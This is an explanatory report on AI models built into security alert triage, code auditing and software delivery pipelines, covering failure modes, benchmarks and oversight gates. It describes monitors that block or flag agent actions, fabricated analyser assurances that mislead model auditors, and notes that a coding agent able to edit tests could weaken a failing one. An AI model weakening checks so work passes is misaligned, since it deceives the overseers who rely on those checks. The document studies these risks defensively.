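# AI models built into security, software and research pipelines: dependence, failure and fallback

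## What it means to build a model into a pipeline

A pipeline is a chain of steps in which each step's output is the next step's input. Organisations ran pipelines long before they had AI. A payroll system, for example, takes in hours worked, computes pay and sends payment orders to a bank. In recent years, organisations have given some steps to AI models, mostly large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply. The best-known families are Claude from Anthropic, GPT from OpenAI and Gemini from Google. Software companies use these models to write and deploy code, security teams use them to sort alerts, and research groups use them to label data, search literature and check proofs.

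Each step of a pipeline is a stage, which can be done by a model, a conventional program or a person. A handoff is the point where one stage passes its output to the next. A chatbot user reads the answer before acting on it, but often nobody reads the output at a handoff before the next stage uses it.

### One alert, from arrival to closure

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a company's monitoring software raises an alert at 02:14 because an accountant's account has logged in from Lisbon, where she has never worked, and downloaded 400 files in ten minutes. Most such alerts are harmless, and there are too many for the security staff to read closely, so the company uses a model to review them, a job a junior analyst used to do.

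The alert goes first to the harness, the software around the model that supplies its instructions, memory and tools. The harness assembles one long text containing standing instructions on how to judge alerts, the alert itself, perhaps some notes on earlier alerts for the same account, and a description of the available tools, which can look up login history, search staff calendars and lock an account. The harness then makes a model call, sending this text to the model, usually over the internet to the supplier's servers.

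The model returns more text, in this case a request, in a fixed format, for the accountant's logins over the past 30 days. The model runs nothing itself. The harness recognises the request, performs the lookup, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. OpenAI's system card (a safety and testing document) for o1, a model from 2024, describes the same arrangement, in which a simple harness "parses Python tool calls from the model's answer and executes them". For web tasks, a different harness gave the model a tidied version of the page's code, sometimes with a screenshot, and requested the next action. A model that repeats this loop many times, choosing and carrying out a series of actions with tools, is called an agent.

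On the second call, the model requests the accountant's calendar, which shows a three-day client visit in Lisbon. On the third, it returns the verdict "benign" and two sentences of explanation. The harness passes only the verdict to the ticketing program, which closes the alert. The explanation goes into a log that probably nobody will read.

Now suppose the trip is real, but someone who knew she was travelling stole her password and logged in. The calendar shows the same entry, the model returns the same verdict and the ticket closes as before.

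The harness strongly affects how well this works. OpenAI reported that two settings improved GPT-5.6's results on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning on unfamiliar tasks, without changing the model itself. One setting kept the model's earlier reasoning available to it, and the other turned on compaction, which condenses a long history so that it still fits in the context window. Similarly, a harness that cut the login history short to save money could turn a correct verdict on the accountant into a wrong one.

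The harness is also a natural place for a gate, a check at a handoff that can stop or correct an output before the next stage uses it. Anthropic uses software as a gate to inspect its own agents' actions before they take effect. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's figures, this gate blocked roughly one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026. A person can also be the gate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a case in which Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline at Anthropic, and an engineer then had to decide whether to deploy the fix.

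### How a model differs from ordinary software

Enter the same income into a tax calculator twice and the same tax comes out twice. A language model offers no such guarantee. It builds its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each position it computes a score for every candidate token, the scores become probabilities, and the software running the model draws one token at random. The probability of candidate i is

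exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

where s is a candidate's score and T, the temperature, is a setting that controls how much chance enters. Suppose the verdict on the accountant came down to two words, "benign" with a score of 2 and "malicious" with a score of 1. At T = 1 the output is "benign" about 73% of the time, so the same alert, with the same model and the same instructions, gets the opposite verdict on roughly one run in four. At T = 0.5 the split is 88 to 12. As T approaches zero the higher score wins almost always, though even then outputs can differ between runs: servers process many customers' requests together, the grouping affects how the arithmetic rounds, and a close call can flip. Chance also enters well before the verdict, since one different lookup early on can lead to a different conclusion.

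A conventional program often crashes or returns an error code when it meets input it cannot handle, but a model nearly always returns something, and its wrong answers are as neatly formatted and confidently worded as its right ones. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5, its main model of 2025, can sometimes "hallucinate citations, mechanisms, or proofs that appear plausible". Far stronger models still make such mistakes. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a batch of mathematical results from an internal model. The Rundown AI reports that it withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it.

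Mistakes in ordinary software can also go unnoticed for years, as a wrong unit conversion might. But that sort of bug usually repeats, and unlike a model's mistake, it comes from a faulty line that a programmer can find and correct. She can then write a test that will catch the bug if it returns.

A model also lacks a complete specification. A sorting routine can be specified in one sentence: the output contains the same items as the input, in order. A programmer can test the code against that sentence, or even prove that the code satisfies it. "Close the alert if it is harmless" is incomplete as a specification, because no one can write down in advance everything that makes an alert harmless. The model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and engineers cannot work out what it will do by reading them. They have to test it on examples instead, and they can test only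 a limited number. A model that handles 300 test alerts without a mistake could still have a true error rate of about 1%. Test results also reflect the whole set-up more than the model alone. OpenAI noted that GPT-5 could be sensitive to its scaffolding (another word for the harness) and to warm-up problems, which are easier questions asked before the real one.

A company that installs a conventional software library can keep that version on its own machines for as long as it likes, but most companies rent their models from a supplier that controls them. The supplier can retrain the model, adjust its safety filters, change a default setting or retire it, which changes how the pipeline behaves even though the customer's own code stays the same. Customers can reduce this risk by using a dated version of the model, until the supplier withdraws it. Open-weight models are the main exception, since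 the customer can download the numbers that make up the model and keep them unchanged, but must then run the hardware.

### Four kinds of failure

The mildest failure in most pipelines is getting no usable answer, because something visibly stops and somebody looks into it. This happens when the supplier's servers go down, the request times out, the model refuses the task, or the output arrives in a format that the next program cannot parse. But a carelessly designed harness can hide the failure by treating a missing verdict as "nothing to report" and closing alerts throughout an outage.

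A wrong answer is worse than no answer because work carries on. It can be a false alarm (false positive), where the model flags something harmless, or a missed case (false negative), where it fails to flag something it should have. People find out about false alarms because someone has to spend time investigating them. A missed case, like the accountant's stolen password, reaches no one. It is the typical silent failure, a wrong output that looks normal and raises no error message. An organisation can count its silent failures only by looking for them. Staff can redo a sample of the work by hand or insert seeded faults, which are known errors placed in the pipeline to measure how often the checks find them.

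A wrong action changes something outside the text. Suppose the model in the example requests the account-locking tool and locks out the accountant on the morning she must file the company's taxes. A later gate could have caught a mistaken verdict, but it comes too late to prevent a lock, a deleted file or a sent email. The harness limits which actions are possible. If it offers no tool for locking accounts, the model cannot lock one, however bad its judgement.

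Change in behaviour over time is the hardest of the four to see, because each answer may look reasonable on its own. The model might close 90% of alerts in spring and 96% in autumn. The supplier may have updated it, someone may have edited the instructions, or the company may have bought new monitoring software that produces more trivial alerts, in which case 96% may be right. Nobody can tell which from a single ticket, and without records from the spring nobody will notice the change.

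These failures overlap. For example, an update by the supplier may first show up as a few wrong answers. They are still worth distinguishing because they need different defences. Resending the request often fixes a missing answer but does little for a wrong one, and after a wrong action it may repeat the damage.

### Three kinds of dependence

The harm from any of these failures depends on what the organisation has come to need from the model. Most obviously, it needs the service to be available. If the supplier's servers fail at 02:14 and alerts pile up until morning, the company depends on those servers, whatever it wrote in its planning documents. The remedy is a fallback, which keeps work going, perhaps at lower quality, when the model fails or its owner withdraws it. A failover is a fallback that sends requests to another model or provider.

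Companies also come to depend on the model behaving as it did before. Engineers adjust the instructions until one particular model gives good results, set thresholds based on its typical outputs, and write the next program to fit its usual format. Failover is therefore only a partial solution. It keeps the service running, but with a model that behaves differently, and the rest of the pipeline may not work well with it. A change in behaviour is easier to overlook than an outage, but it probably deserves as much attention.

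The last dependence is on people who can still do the work, or at least check it, and it grows as they practise less. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that agents at OpenAI now handle some of the troubleshooting that internal support teams used to do, and that staff turn less often to the human-run support channels. That is a reasonable saving, but it leaves fewer routine cases for the people who would have to take over if the agents failed. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents, according to The Rundown AI. A team that made that trade would have far fewer people to check the agents' work.

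Checking is already scarce in science. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), drawn from conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, puts validating AI-generated ideas first among the questions facing policymakers and funders. When people cannot keep up with the checking, they are tempted into over-reliance, which means accepting a system's output without the checking that its error rate calls for. They may also be tempted to have a second model do the checking, which helps only to the extent that the two models fail on different cases. If the models have correlated errors, meaning that they fail on the same cases more often than they would by chance, the second will pass much of what the first got wrong.

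### How far embedding has gone

The most detailed figures come from AI companies, which are probably among the heaviest users because they have ready access to their own models and staff who know them well. *AI Coding Writes 75% of Google Code but Fails Security* (Blake, 2026) reports Google's April 2026 announcement that AI generated 75% of its new production code, up from 50% the previous autumn, with engineers approving the code.

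An agent that can write code may still be unable to complete a research task unaided. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often the company's agents complete a delegated research task without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI reports that this rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The mix of tasks changed over the period, so part of the rise may come from researchers learning what to delegate. Success also varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex inference coding, which is writing the software that runs finished models.

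A rate of 46% makes delegation worthwhile for anyone building a pipeline, but somebody still has to find out which results to keep.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work and fully autonomous in none of it, IT之家 reports. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude grader assigned the level of automation. The measurement is therefore itself a pipeline with a model at two consecutive stages, which is some reason to treat 26% as approximate.

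Google DeepMind's safety report on its newest model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and found humans still involved even where some components were automated. This is compatible with AI generating three quarters of the code, because a model can write most of the lines in a change that a person directs.

According to IT之家, Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring flags about 100,000 agent transcripts a week for a closer look, and only about 50 of them reach a human reviewer.

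## Security operations: alert triage and code auditing

A security operations centre (SOC) is a team that watches an organisation's computers for signs of attack, usually around the clock. Much of its work is triage, which means deciding which alerts, such as one about an accountant's login from Lisbon, deserve a full investigation. Kelly (2026) reports in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* that AI is fast becoming a mainstay of these centres, though trust in it lags behind.

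### From detection rule to closed alert

Triage begins with a detection rule, such as "raise an alert when an account logs in from a new country and then downloads more than 100 files in an hour". A central log system, called a SIEM (security information and event management), collects records from laptops, servers and network equipment and raises an alert when they match a rule. Rule writers keep the rules broad because attackers can easily evade narrow ones, so most alerts turn out to come from harmless activity.

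*Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* (Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, 2026) describes how alerts are investigated at a university's operations centre, where researchers served as entry-level analysts. The analyst claims an alert, notes the network addresses and times in it, looks up the outside address in databases of known threats, searches the logs for related traffic and writes up the findings. These steps happen in different tools, so a good part of the job is copying an address or a device name from one tool to the next.

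Finally, the analyst either closes the alert as harmless or escalates it to a more experienced colleague. Escalating a harmless alert takes up some of the colleague's time. If she closes an alert about a real attack, the failure is silent, because probably nobody will look at that alert again unless the centre re-examines a sample of its closed alerts. Yet a model also saves work by closing alerts, since one that escalated everything would leave the analysts with the same queue as before.

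### Five agent designs that missed attacks

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) introduces ALERT-BENCH, a test of alert triage. It replays four days of recorded server and network activity through a working SIEM. The recording contains a known attack, so the researchers can tell which alerts belong to it. Of the 1,247 alerts in their sample, 225 are part of the attack and the other 1,022 are harmless. An agent receives one alert and a set of search tools, decides what to look up, and then escalates or closes the alert.

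The researchers ran five common agent designs, all on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025:

- Direct-Prompt makes up to three searches and answers.
- ReAct lets each search result guide the next search.
- Self-Consistency runs the ReAct investigation three times and takes a majority vote.
- Self-Refine has the model criticise and revise its own decision.
- Chain-of-Verification has the model write checking questions about its decision, answer them and then revise.

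Direct-Prompt, the simplest method, performed best but still wrongly closed 91 of the 225 attack alerts (40.4%). Chain-of-Verification wrongly closed 70.2% and used more than six times as many tokens.

The transcripts suggest several reasons, and the clearest is how the agents treated empty searches. ReAct closed 30.3% of the attack alerts when at least one search returned a record, and 98.6% when none did. But an empty result shows only that one search found nothing. Many of the attack alerts came from directory enumeration, in which the attacker's program requests a long list of guessed web addresses to see which exist. A guessed address may appear in the logs only once, so an agent that searches for it finds nothing else and treats the alert as an isolated glitch. A search for the sender would probably have turned up the other requests.

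This pattern may arise partly because attacks that leave few traces are harder to recognise anyway. The habit is easy to miss from the outside because it usually leads to the right decision. Across the five designs, investigations that found no records ended in 937 correct closures and 211 missed attacks.

Self-review made triage decisions less accurate. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong, and Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 but made 132 wrong. Self-Refine mostly changed closures to escalations, raising false alarms from 8 to 65, while Chain-of-Verification dismissed real attacks the model had first caught, reducing the number caught from 121 to 67. In most of Self-Refine's reversals, the model had retrieved no new records and had only reinterpreted those it already had.

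The agents also gathered less evidence before closing an alert than before escalating one, when they should have gathered more. ReAct averaged 0.92 searches that returned results before a closure and 1.24 before an escalation.

Newer models would probably miss fewer attacks, especially if someone gives them the right evidence. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports a test in which each alert came with a recording of the relevant network traffic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised all 50 real attacks and 46 of 50 false alarms. GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper model, got 75% of the same alerts right and only 51% of a second set. The choice of model clearly matters, but these agents did not have to find the right logs themselves, so their scores provide little evidence about whether newer models search better.

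### A design with a challenger and a judge

Tsegai and colleagues then built their own design, AIDA, to avoid these failures. Its four components share a running record of the evidence. The Strategist, a model, selects the searches, and the Executor, a conventional program, runs them. After at most five searches, the Strategist must give a verdict and cite its evidence. The Adversary, a separate model call, receives the verdict and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning, and checks for contradictions and gaps. The Judge, another model call, then decides the case or sends it back for more evidence, for at most three rounds.

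AIDA's rules require more to close an alert than to escalate it. The Judge needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate, but to close an alert it needs either positive evidence of a harmless explanation or a search thorough enough to justify stopping. A search that finds nothing counts as a gap in the evidence.

With the same model and alerts, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attacks (3.1%) and raised 12 false alarms. Each alert took about 13 seconds to process and cost about 11 cents.

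The Strategist's way of searching and its instructions seem to account for the extra attacks caught, while the Adversary and the Judge mainly removed false alarms. The Judge overturned the Strategist 31 times, and each time it correctly closed a false alarm, so none of the reversals recovered a missed attack. In a smaller test on 300 alerts, the Strategist alone caught 50 of 54 attacks, the same number as the full design, but raised five false alarms instead of one. The instructions included warnings that an empty search does not prove an alert harmless, and that with scanning attacks the alert itself may be the only evidence. Running the Strategist alone also takes less than a fifth of the tokens that the full design uses.

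A study from Oslo also suggests that structured search helps, though its evidence is weaker. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) gave four small models a menu of prepared log queries and a keyword search, then used separate model calls to summarise the results and reach a verdict. The models identified the attack in 81% to 100% of runs, compared with 0% without this structure. However, in the unstructured runs the models received only a summary of event counts, so "uncertain", which GPT-5-mini answered every time, was a sensible verdict.

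The Oslo researchers also tested each model on a single invented alert, which read "Suspicious behaviour", 100 times with logs from an attack and 100 times with logs from a quiet period. This measures how consistent the models are on one case, but not how they would do on others. With the quiet logs, GPT-5-mini answered "uncertain" in all 100 runs, so an analyst would have had to look at every one.

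### Would a simple rule do as well?

AIDA's result looks much weaker once the alerts are sorted by detection rule. Two rules, both of which fire on a web server's "400" error response, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A one-line program that escalates every alert from those two rules and closes the rest would catch 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, while AIDA caught 96.9% with 12 false alarms.

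Tsegai and colleagues publish this breakdown and note the concentration, but they do not compare AIDA with such a rule. In their closest check, they looked for attack alerts whose log line, ignoring the time and process number, also appeared in harmless activity, and found three. That makes it unlikely that identical-looking alerts explain the other designs' misses and, if anything, suggests that the task was easy.

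In AIDA's defence, nobody could have chosen those two rules without first seeing the answers. On a busy public website, faulty software and harmless crawlers set off such errors too. The five ordinary designs faced the same easy split and still missed at least 40% of the attacks, so the findings about empty searches and self-review hold.

The test cannot show whether AIDA can separate attacks from harmless activity when both set off the same rules. Only five attack alerts came from outside the two web-server rules, and AIDA caught one of them. A second recording is somewhat better evidence because it has a wider range of attacks, including password cracking and data theft. AIDA caught 19 of the 20 attack alerts in this recording and raised two false alarms. The result is encouraging, but the sample is small and there is again no comparison with a simple rule.

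Scoring each alert separately also misrepresents how much the misses matter. SentinelLABS's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)*, a critique from a security vendor's research lab, faults four earlier benchmarks for treating security as isolated questions when real teams work through queues of related alerts. ALERT-BENCH makes the agent find its own evidence, as one of those four, Microsoft's ExCyTIn-Bench, already did, but it still scores alerts one at a time. Direct-Prompt missed 91 alerts but escalated 134 others from the same attack campaign, so a real analyst would very likely have noticed the intruder. AIDA missed seven, but these included one of only two alerts for privilege escalation, the stage at which an intruder gains administrator rights, and that miss could matter more than dozens of missed scanning alerts.

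### When attacks are rare

About 18% of the alerts in ALERT-BENCH belong to an attack. Real centres handle tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which only a negligible fraction turn out to be confirmed break-ins, and this changes what an escalation means. If p is the share of alerts that are attacks, r the share of attacks the model catches and f the share of harmless alerts it wrongly escalates, then the share of escalated alerts that are real attacks is

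rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

On the main benchmark, AIDA caught 218 of 225 attacks (96.9%) and wrongly escalated 12 of 1,022 harmless alerts (about 1.17%). If a centre received 10,000 alerts, of which 10 were attacks, AIDA would at those rates catch 9.7 of the attacks on average and wrongly escalate about 117 of the 9,990 harmless alerts. Roughly one escalated alert in 13 would be an attack.

| Setting | Alerts | Attacks | Attacks caught | False alarms | Real attacks among escalated alerts |
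|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main benchmark | 1,247 | 225 | 218 | 12 | 95% |
| Second recording | 337 | 20 | 19 | 2 | 90% |
| Hypothetical centre, main benchmark's rates | 10,000 | 10 | 9.7 | 117 | 8% |

The first and last rows describe the same system with the same error rates. A buyer who reads "95% precision" should therefore ask what share of the test alerts were attacks. Overall accuracy is even less informative, because a program that dismissed all 10,000 alerts would be right 99.9% of the time.

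An analyst would still much rather have 127 alerts than 10,000, and the reduction would cost about $1,100 at AIDA's prices. Assuming that the 3% miss rate would hold at a real centre is more worrying, because attackers there do more than scan websites.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) reports less favourable results from a simulation of a large company's systems in which attacks were rarer. It used Google's Gemini models for triage. When a model made the decisions, it removed 90% of the false alarms it saw, but also 31% to 44% of the attacks.

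Canale then restricted the model with a fixed policy. Conventional software scored each alert for risk, and alerts scoring 0.9 or more went straight to analysts without a model call. The model could close a lower-scoring alert only if it reported a confidence of at least 0.9. Over three simulated periods, the full pipeline kept 61% of all attacks at 5.8 false alarms a day, and the model closed none of the 25 attacks left to it. Over three fresh periods, the model closed four attacks and the pipeline kept 57%. The pipeline detected 17% of attacks of types not used in tuning. The policy limited which alerts the model could close, but it could not recover attacks that earlier detection stages had missed.

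### Code auditing and false assurances

Security teams also use models to audit code for flaws that an attacker could exploit. Many pipelines pair the model with a static analyser, a conventional program that examines code without running it. The analyser's notes can contain alarms, such as "nothing stops this index from running past the end of the array", and assurances, such as "line 12 checks the index before use". The model reads the code and the notes, then returns a verdict. Both alarms and assurances can be wrong, so it matters a great deal whether the model checks them.

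Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, measured this with 916 pairs of functions (short units of a program) written in C or C++. Each pair contains a function with a known security flaw and the same function after its developers fixed it. An auditor should flag the flawed version and clear the fixed one. The researchers kept the code the same and varied only the notes. Some notes were true, some falsely assured the auditor that a flawed function contained the missing check, and some raised a false alarm that a fixed function still lacked it. One false assurance cited line 12 as the place where the program checks a number, but anyone who looked at line 12 could see that it only ends the function and returns an error code. The researchers ran 16,572 audits with eleven model configurations from four vendors.

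True notes raised accuracy by about two percentage points, which could be due to chance. Compared with true notes about the same operations, false assurances cut the share of flawed functions detected by 19 points for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and by 11 to 14 points for three other models. False alarms did not significantly lower any model's accuracy. For DeepSeek's chat model, they raised accuracy on the fixed functions from 67% to 79%, apparently because the alarm pointed the model to the right line, where it found the check.

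The answers show a similar difference. DeepSeek's chat model disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers but false assurances in only 28%. When Liu and Gao explicitly asked it to verify each claim, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it could usually spot a false assurance but mostly did not check for one unless asked. Being told that everything is in order tends to end a search, whereas being told that something is missing prompts one. The empty searches in alert triage had a similar effect, and the calendar entry that placed the accountant in Lisbon was the same sort of assurance. One Alibaba model, Qwen-Plus, was an exception on the first set of functions. It disputed false assurances slightly more often than false alarms and was not misled by them, though on a later set they lowered its score by 11 points.

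Liu and Gao tested the obvious remedy of telling the model to be sceptical by rewording each assurance as a claim to verify. Accuracy under false assurances rose by 18 points, but when they repeated the test on 192 new pairs, the gain was only about 8 points and no longer statistically significant. A team that had tried a few prompts and deployed the best without retesting it would have been too confident in the rewording.

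Moving the check into a separate step worked better. One model call compares every claim with the code and passes any contradictions to the auditing call. On 300 unseen pairs, this raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the notes were true. The gain was about twice the loss that false assurances had caused on those functions, perhaps because a refuted assurance also shows exactly where a check is missing. Qwen-Plus gained 6 points under false assurances, and its detection of flaws fell by 5 points when the notes were true, but neither change was significant.

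The study used fabricated notes about single, mostly short functions, and most of the models ran without extended reasoning. An agent that can explore a whole codebase may behave differently. Real analysers' mistakes may also be harder to refute than a citation of the wrong line, which would make the harm larger. Even so, the study suggests that teams building such pipelines should check the analyser's assurances that code is safe before they check for false alarms, which are usually their main concern.

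### What security staff hand over

Security staff have been fairly cautious about what they let models decide. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025), an early field study, analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts mostly asked what an unfamiliar command did or how to word a message, and reached their own verdicts. They had little choice, since the model had no access to the security operations centre's internal systems.

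*Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) draws on 892 posts from Reddit's security forums, written between December 2022 and September 2025. Triage and incident response was the most discussed use, but posts describing adopted tools mentioned writing scripts (28%) and reports (26%) more often than triage (18%). An analyst can check a script by running it, and a bad paragraph in a report does little harm. In triage, a person usually had to approve what the model proposed. Some teams let the model close noisy, low-impact alerts and escalate the outliers. Only five posts described fully autonomous handling, which in one case included disabling suspicious accounts.

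The Reddit posts were favourable about speed, but 55 of the 58 opinions on reliability were negative. One analyst reported that triage time had fallen from about 45 minutes to under two. Another said that correcting the model took nearly four times as much effort as dealing with incidents. Nath and colleagues could not verify who the posters were, and Reddit users are probably more interested in new tools than the average analyst. The posts are also more than a year old, and reported use was rising quickly when the sample ended, so full autonomy is probably more common now.

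Such claims are more common than measurements of time saved on real tickets. Banstola and colleagues built an assistant on an open-weight OpenAI model that ran inside the university's own network. They timed themselves handling eight tickets, each once by hand and once with the assistant, alternating which came first. They report a saving of about 40%, but their published times add up to 105 minutes by hand and 68 with the assistant, a saving of 36%.

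The assistant cut the time by 56% when the manual pass came first, but by only 4% when the assistant went first. Whoever handles a ticket for the second time already knows the answer, so the first figure overstates the assistant's benefit and the second understates it. A fairer comparison uses only the first attempts, which took about 16 minutes by hand and 10 with the assistant, a saving of 37%. However, this compares four tickets with four different ones, and the people who timed the work had also built the tool.

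On another ticket, the assistant reported an attack on a web server, relying on the alert's label and the sender's bad reputation, and recommended isolating the machine. The analyst told it to look at the actual traffic. The request was for an image file with "Reverse(1)" in its name, and the detection rule had matched the word "reverse". The assistant then changed its verdict to a likely false alarm. It had the tools to check the traffic from the start, but used them only after a person had read its report and doubted it. At the average of 8.5 minutes per assisted ticket, reviewing the 127 escalated alerts in the base-rate example would take one analyst about 18 hours.

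## Software: from code generation to changes in production

Software developers seem to hand over more work to AI than security analysts do. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, 68% of whom used coding agents every day at work. Agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex read a company's code, edit files, run commands and test their own changes. Many can also access the systems that run the finished software.

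### From a request to a running service

Suppose an online shop wants to offer partial refunds. A developer describes the feature in two sentences, and the agent searches the repository of the company's code and its history for the parts that handle payments, which store amounts in cents. The developer does not mention that the company bought a smaller shop two years ago and keeps that shop's orders in a separate table, with amounts in euros. The people who worked on the acquisition know this, but nobody wrote it down.

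The agent writes refund code that treats every amount as cents. It is working on a copy of the code, so its edits cannot affect customers yet. But unless someone restricts the commands it runs, they have the same access as the developer's account, which may include saved passwords and keys to cloud services.

Automated tests come next. They run the code on sample inputs and compare the results with the right answers. They are good at catching crashes and changes that break older features. But the agent often writes the tests for a new feature too, and in this example all its sample orders are in cents, so the tests pass. If the agent can edit tests, it can also weaken one that fails.

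The agent then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add the change to the shared code. A colleague, another model or both review it. They see the changed lines and that the automated checks passed. They may well spot clumsy or risky code in those lines, but the table in euros is not among them. Once a reviewer approves, the merge adds the change to the main version of the code, where it can clash with changes other people made in the meantime. Rerunning the tests catches only the clashes that some test covers.

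Deployment puts the new version on the servers, usually first in staging, a practice copy of the system, and then in production, the live system that customers use. An agent that deploys code needs credentials for those servers and can often change their settings too. The shop's staging database contains only invented orders with prices in cents, so refunds work there. The production database also contains orders from the old shop with prices in euros, so a customer who returns a €40 item from one of those orders receives 40 cents.

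Once the software is running, agents may read its logs, restart services, repair data or undo a bad release. This work involves live data, so a mistake takes effect at once. An incorrect refund of 40 cents is still a valid payment and raises no error, so an agent watching the logs sees no sign of a problem, and the shop will probably learn of it from the customer.

### Code that works but is not safe

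Mistakes like the refund are hard to count, because someone can spot them only if they know the fact that the code didn't account for. Security flaws are easier to measure, since researchers can attack the finished program and see whether the attack works.

In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) built 450 tasks from 150 flaws in real software. They removed the code around each flaw, sometimes one function and sometimes thousands of lines, and asked six agents to write it again from a description of what it should do. The description did not mention security. Hidden tests then checked whether the program worked and whether an attack on the original flaw succeeded. The agents produced working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. The best agent, running Claude Fable 5, produced code that both worked and resisted the attack on only 25.1% of them.

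In one task, an agent running the Chinese model Kimi K3 had to rebuild a service that imports data from an uploaded archive. The task description required it to read each file as YAML, a text format for structured data. The agent read eleven related files, then wrote and tested a 207-line program. It found and fixed a bug with corrupt archives, then added more checks. The program passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. The agent had used the default YAML reader, which creates any type of program object specified in the file, so an attacker can upload a file that makes the server create a dangerous object. The agents running Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe reader instead.

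The agents did best when the defence was part of the code they were working on. For memory errors, which a length check often prevents, 34% of attempts were both working and secure, compared with 0.7% for flaws that expose information the program should withhold. The difference makes sense because a good programmer adds length checks out of habit, but has to know or work out which customer details a page may show. *SecureVibe* (2026) similarly reports that agents that produce insecure code usually fail to plan and test for unstated security requirements.

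A one-sentence reminder to write secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of solutions that were both working and secure from 24.7% to 46.2%, while its share of working solutions fell by 1.5 percentage points. Even with the reminder, results for information leaks stayed near the bottom.

These results show that a program can pass its functional tests and still be easy to attack. The figures don't measure the share of ordinary code that is insecure, because every task comes from a place where the original software had a security flaw, and Wu and colleagues favoured difficult cases. The results also don't show that agents write less secure code than people do, since the original code failed every one of these security tests.

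AI models seem to be improving more slowly at writing secure code than at writing code that works. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test with 186 Python tasks. The best set-up, which used Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code on 57% of tasks and code that was both working and secure on 11.8%, so about 21% of its working solutions were secure. In the newer test, 28% of GPT-5.6 Sol's working solutions were secure, but the comparison is rough because the tasks differ.

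An agent also picks up assumptions from the surrounding code. Sun and colleagues removed code at the site of a known flaw in real C and C++ projects and had five agents write the missing code. Each of the 20 tasks had two versions, identical except that similar code elsewhere in the project included the necessary safety check in one and lacked it in the other. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in 91% of runs with the safe examples and 42% with the unsafe ones. The average difference across the five agents was 35 percentage points.

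When the researchers asked the agents to review their own flawed code for bugs, the agents found the flaw in about 70% of cases. Similarly, the models that Liu and Gao tested on false assurances could often find the problem but mostly did not look for it unless asked. A warning not to copy bugs from existing code narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The effect was much smaller where the agents did not need to consult the existing code. In a second experiment, three agents each built a new web application alongside unrelated ones. When the existing applications were insecure, the share of correct and secure results was only 3.4 points lower on average. The larger figure comes from tasks chosen because the project contained similar code. Such tasks are common in maintenance work, so an old flaw can spread as agents add features.

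### How accepted code holds up

Studies of real projects are more favourable to the agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 37,623 pull requests made by five coding agents and by people in public projects from December 2024 to July 2025. Developers reverted 6.1% of the changes by OpenAI's Codex within 90 days of merging them, compared with 11.5% of those by people and 14.5% of those by Devin, another of the agents. The revert rates for the other three agents did not differ significantly from the rate for people.

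Kraishan also searched the added lines for suspicious patterns, such as a password written directly into the code. At least one appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones. Claude Code was the exception at 9.5%, though its pull requests were several times longer than the others.

*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written code with older human code from the same projects. It identified the AI code from comments in which developers credit a model, such as "generated by ChatGPT". A static analyser raised 10.0 alerts per thousand lines of AI-written code and 13.6 per thousand lines of human code. However, roughly half of the alerts concerned unused or ineffective code, which is more untidy than dangerous, and both groups had about 0.5 high-risk alerts per thousand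 lines. Commits with AI code needed more follow-up changes over the next 30 to 90 days.

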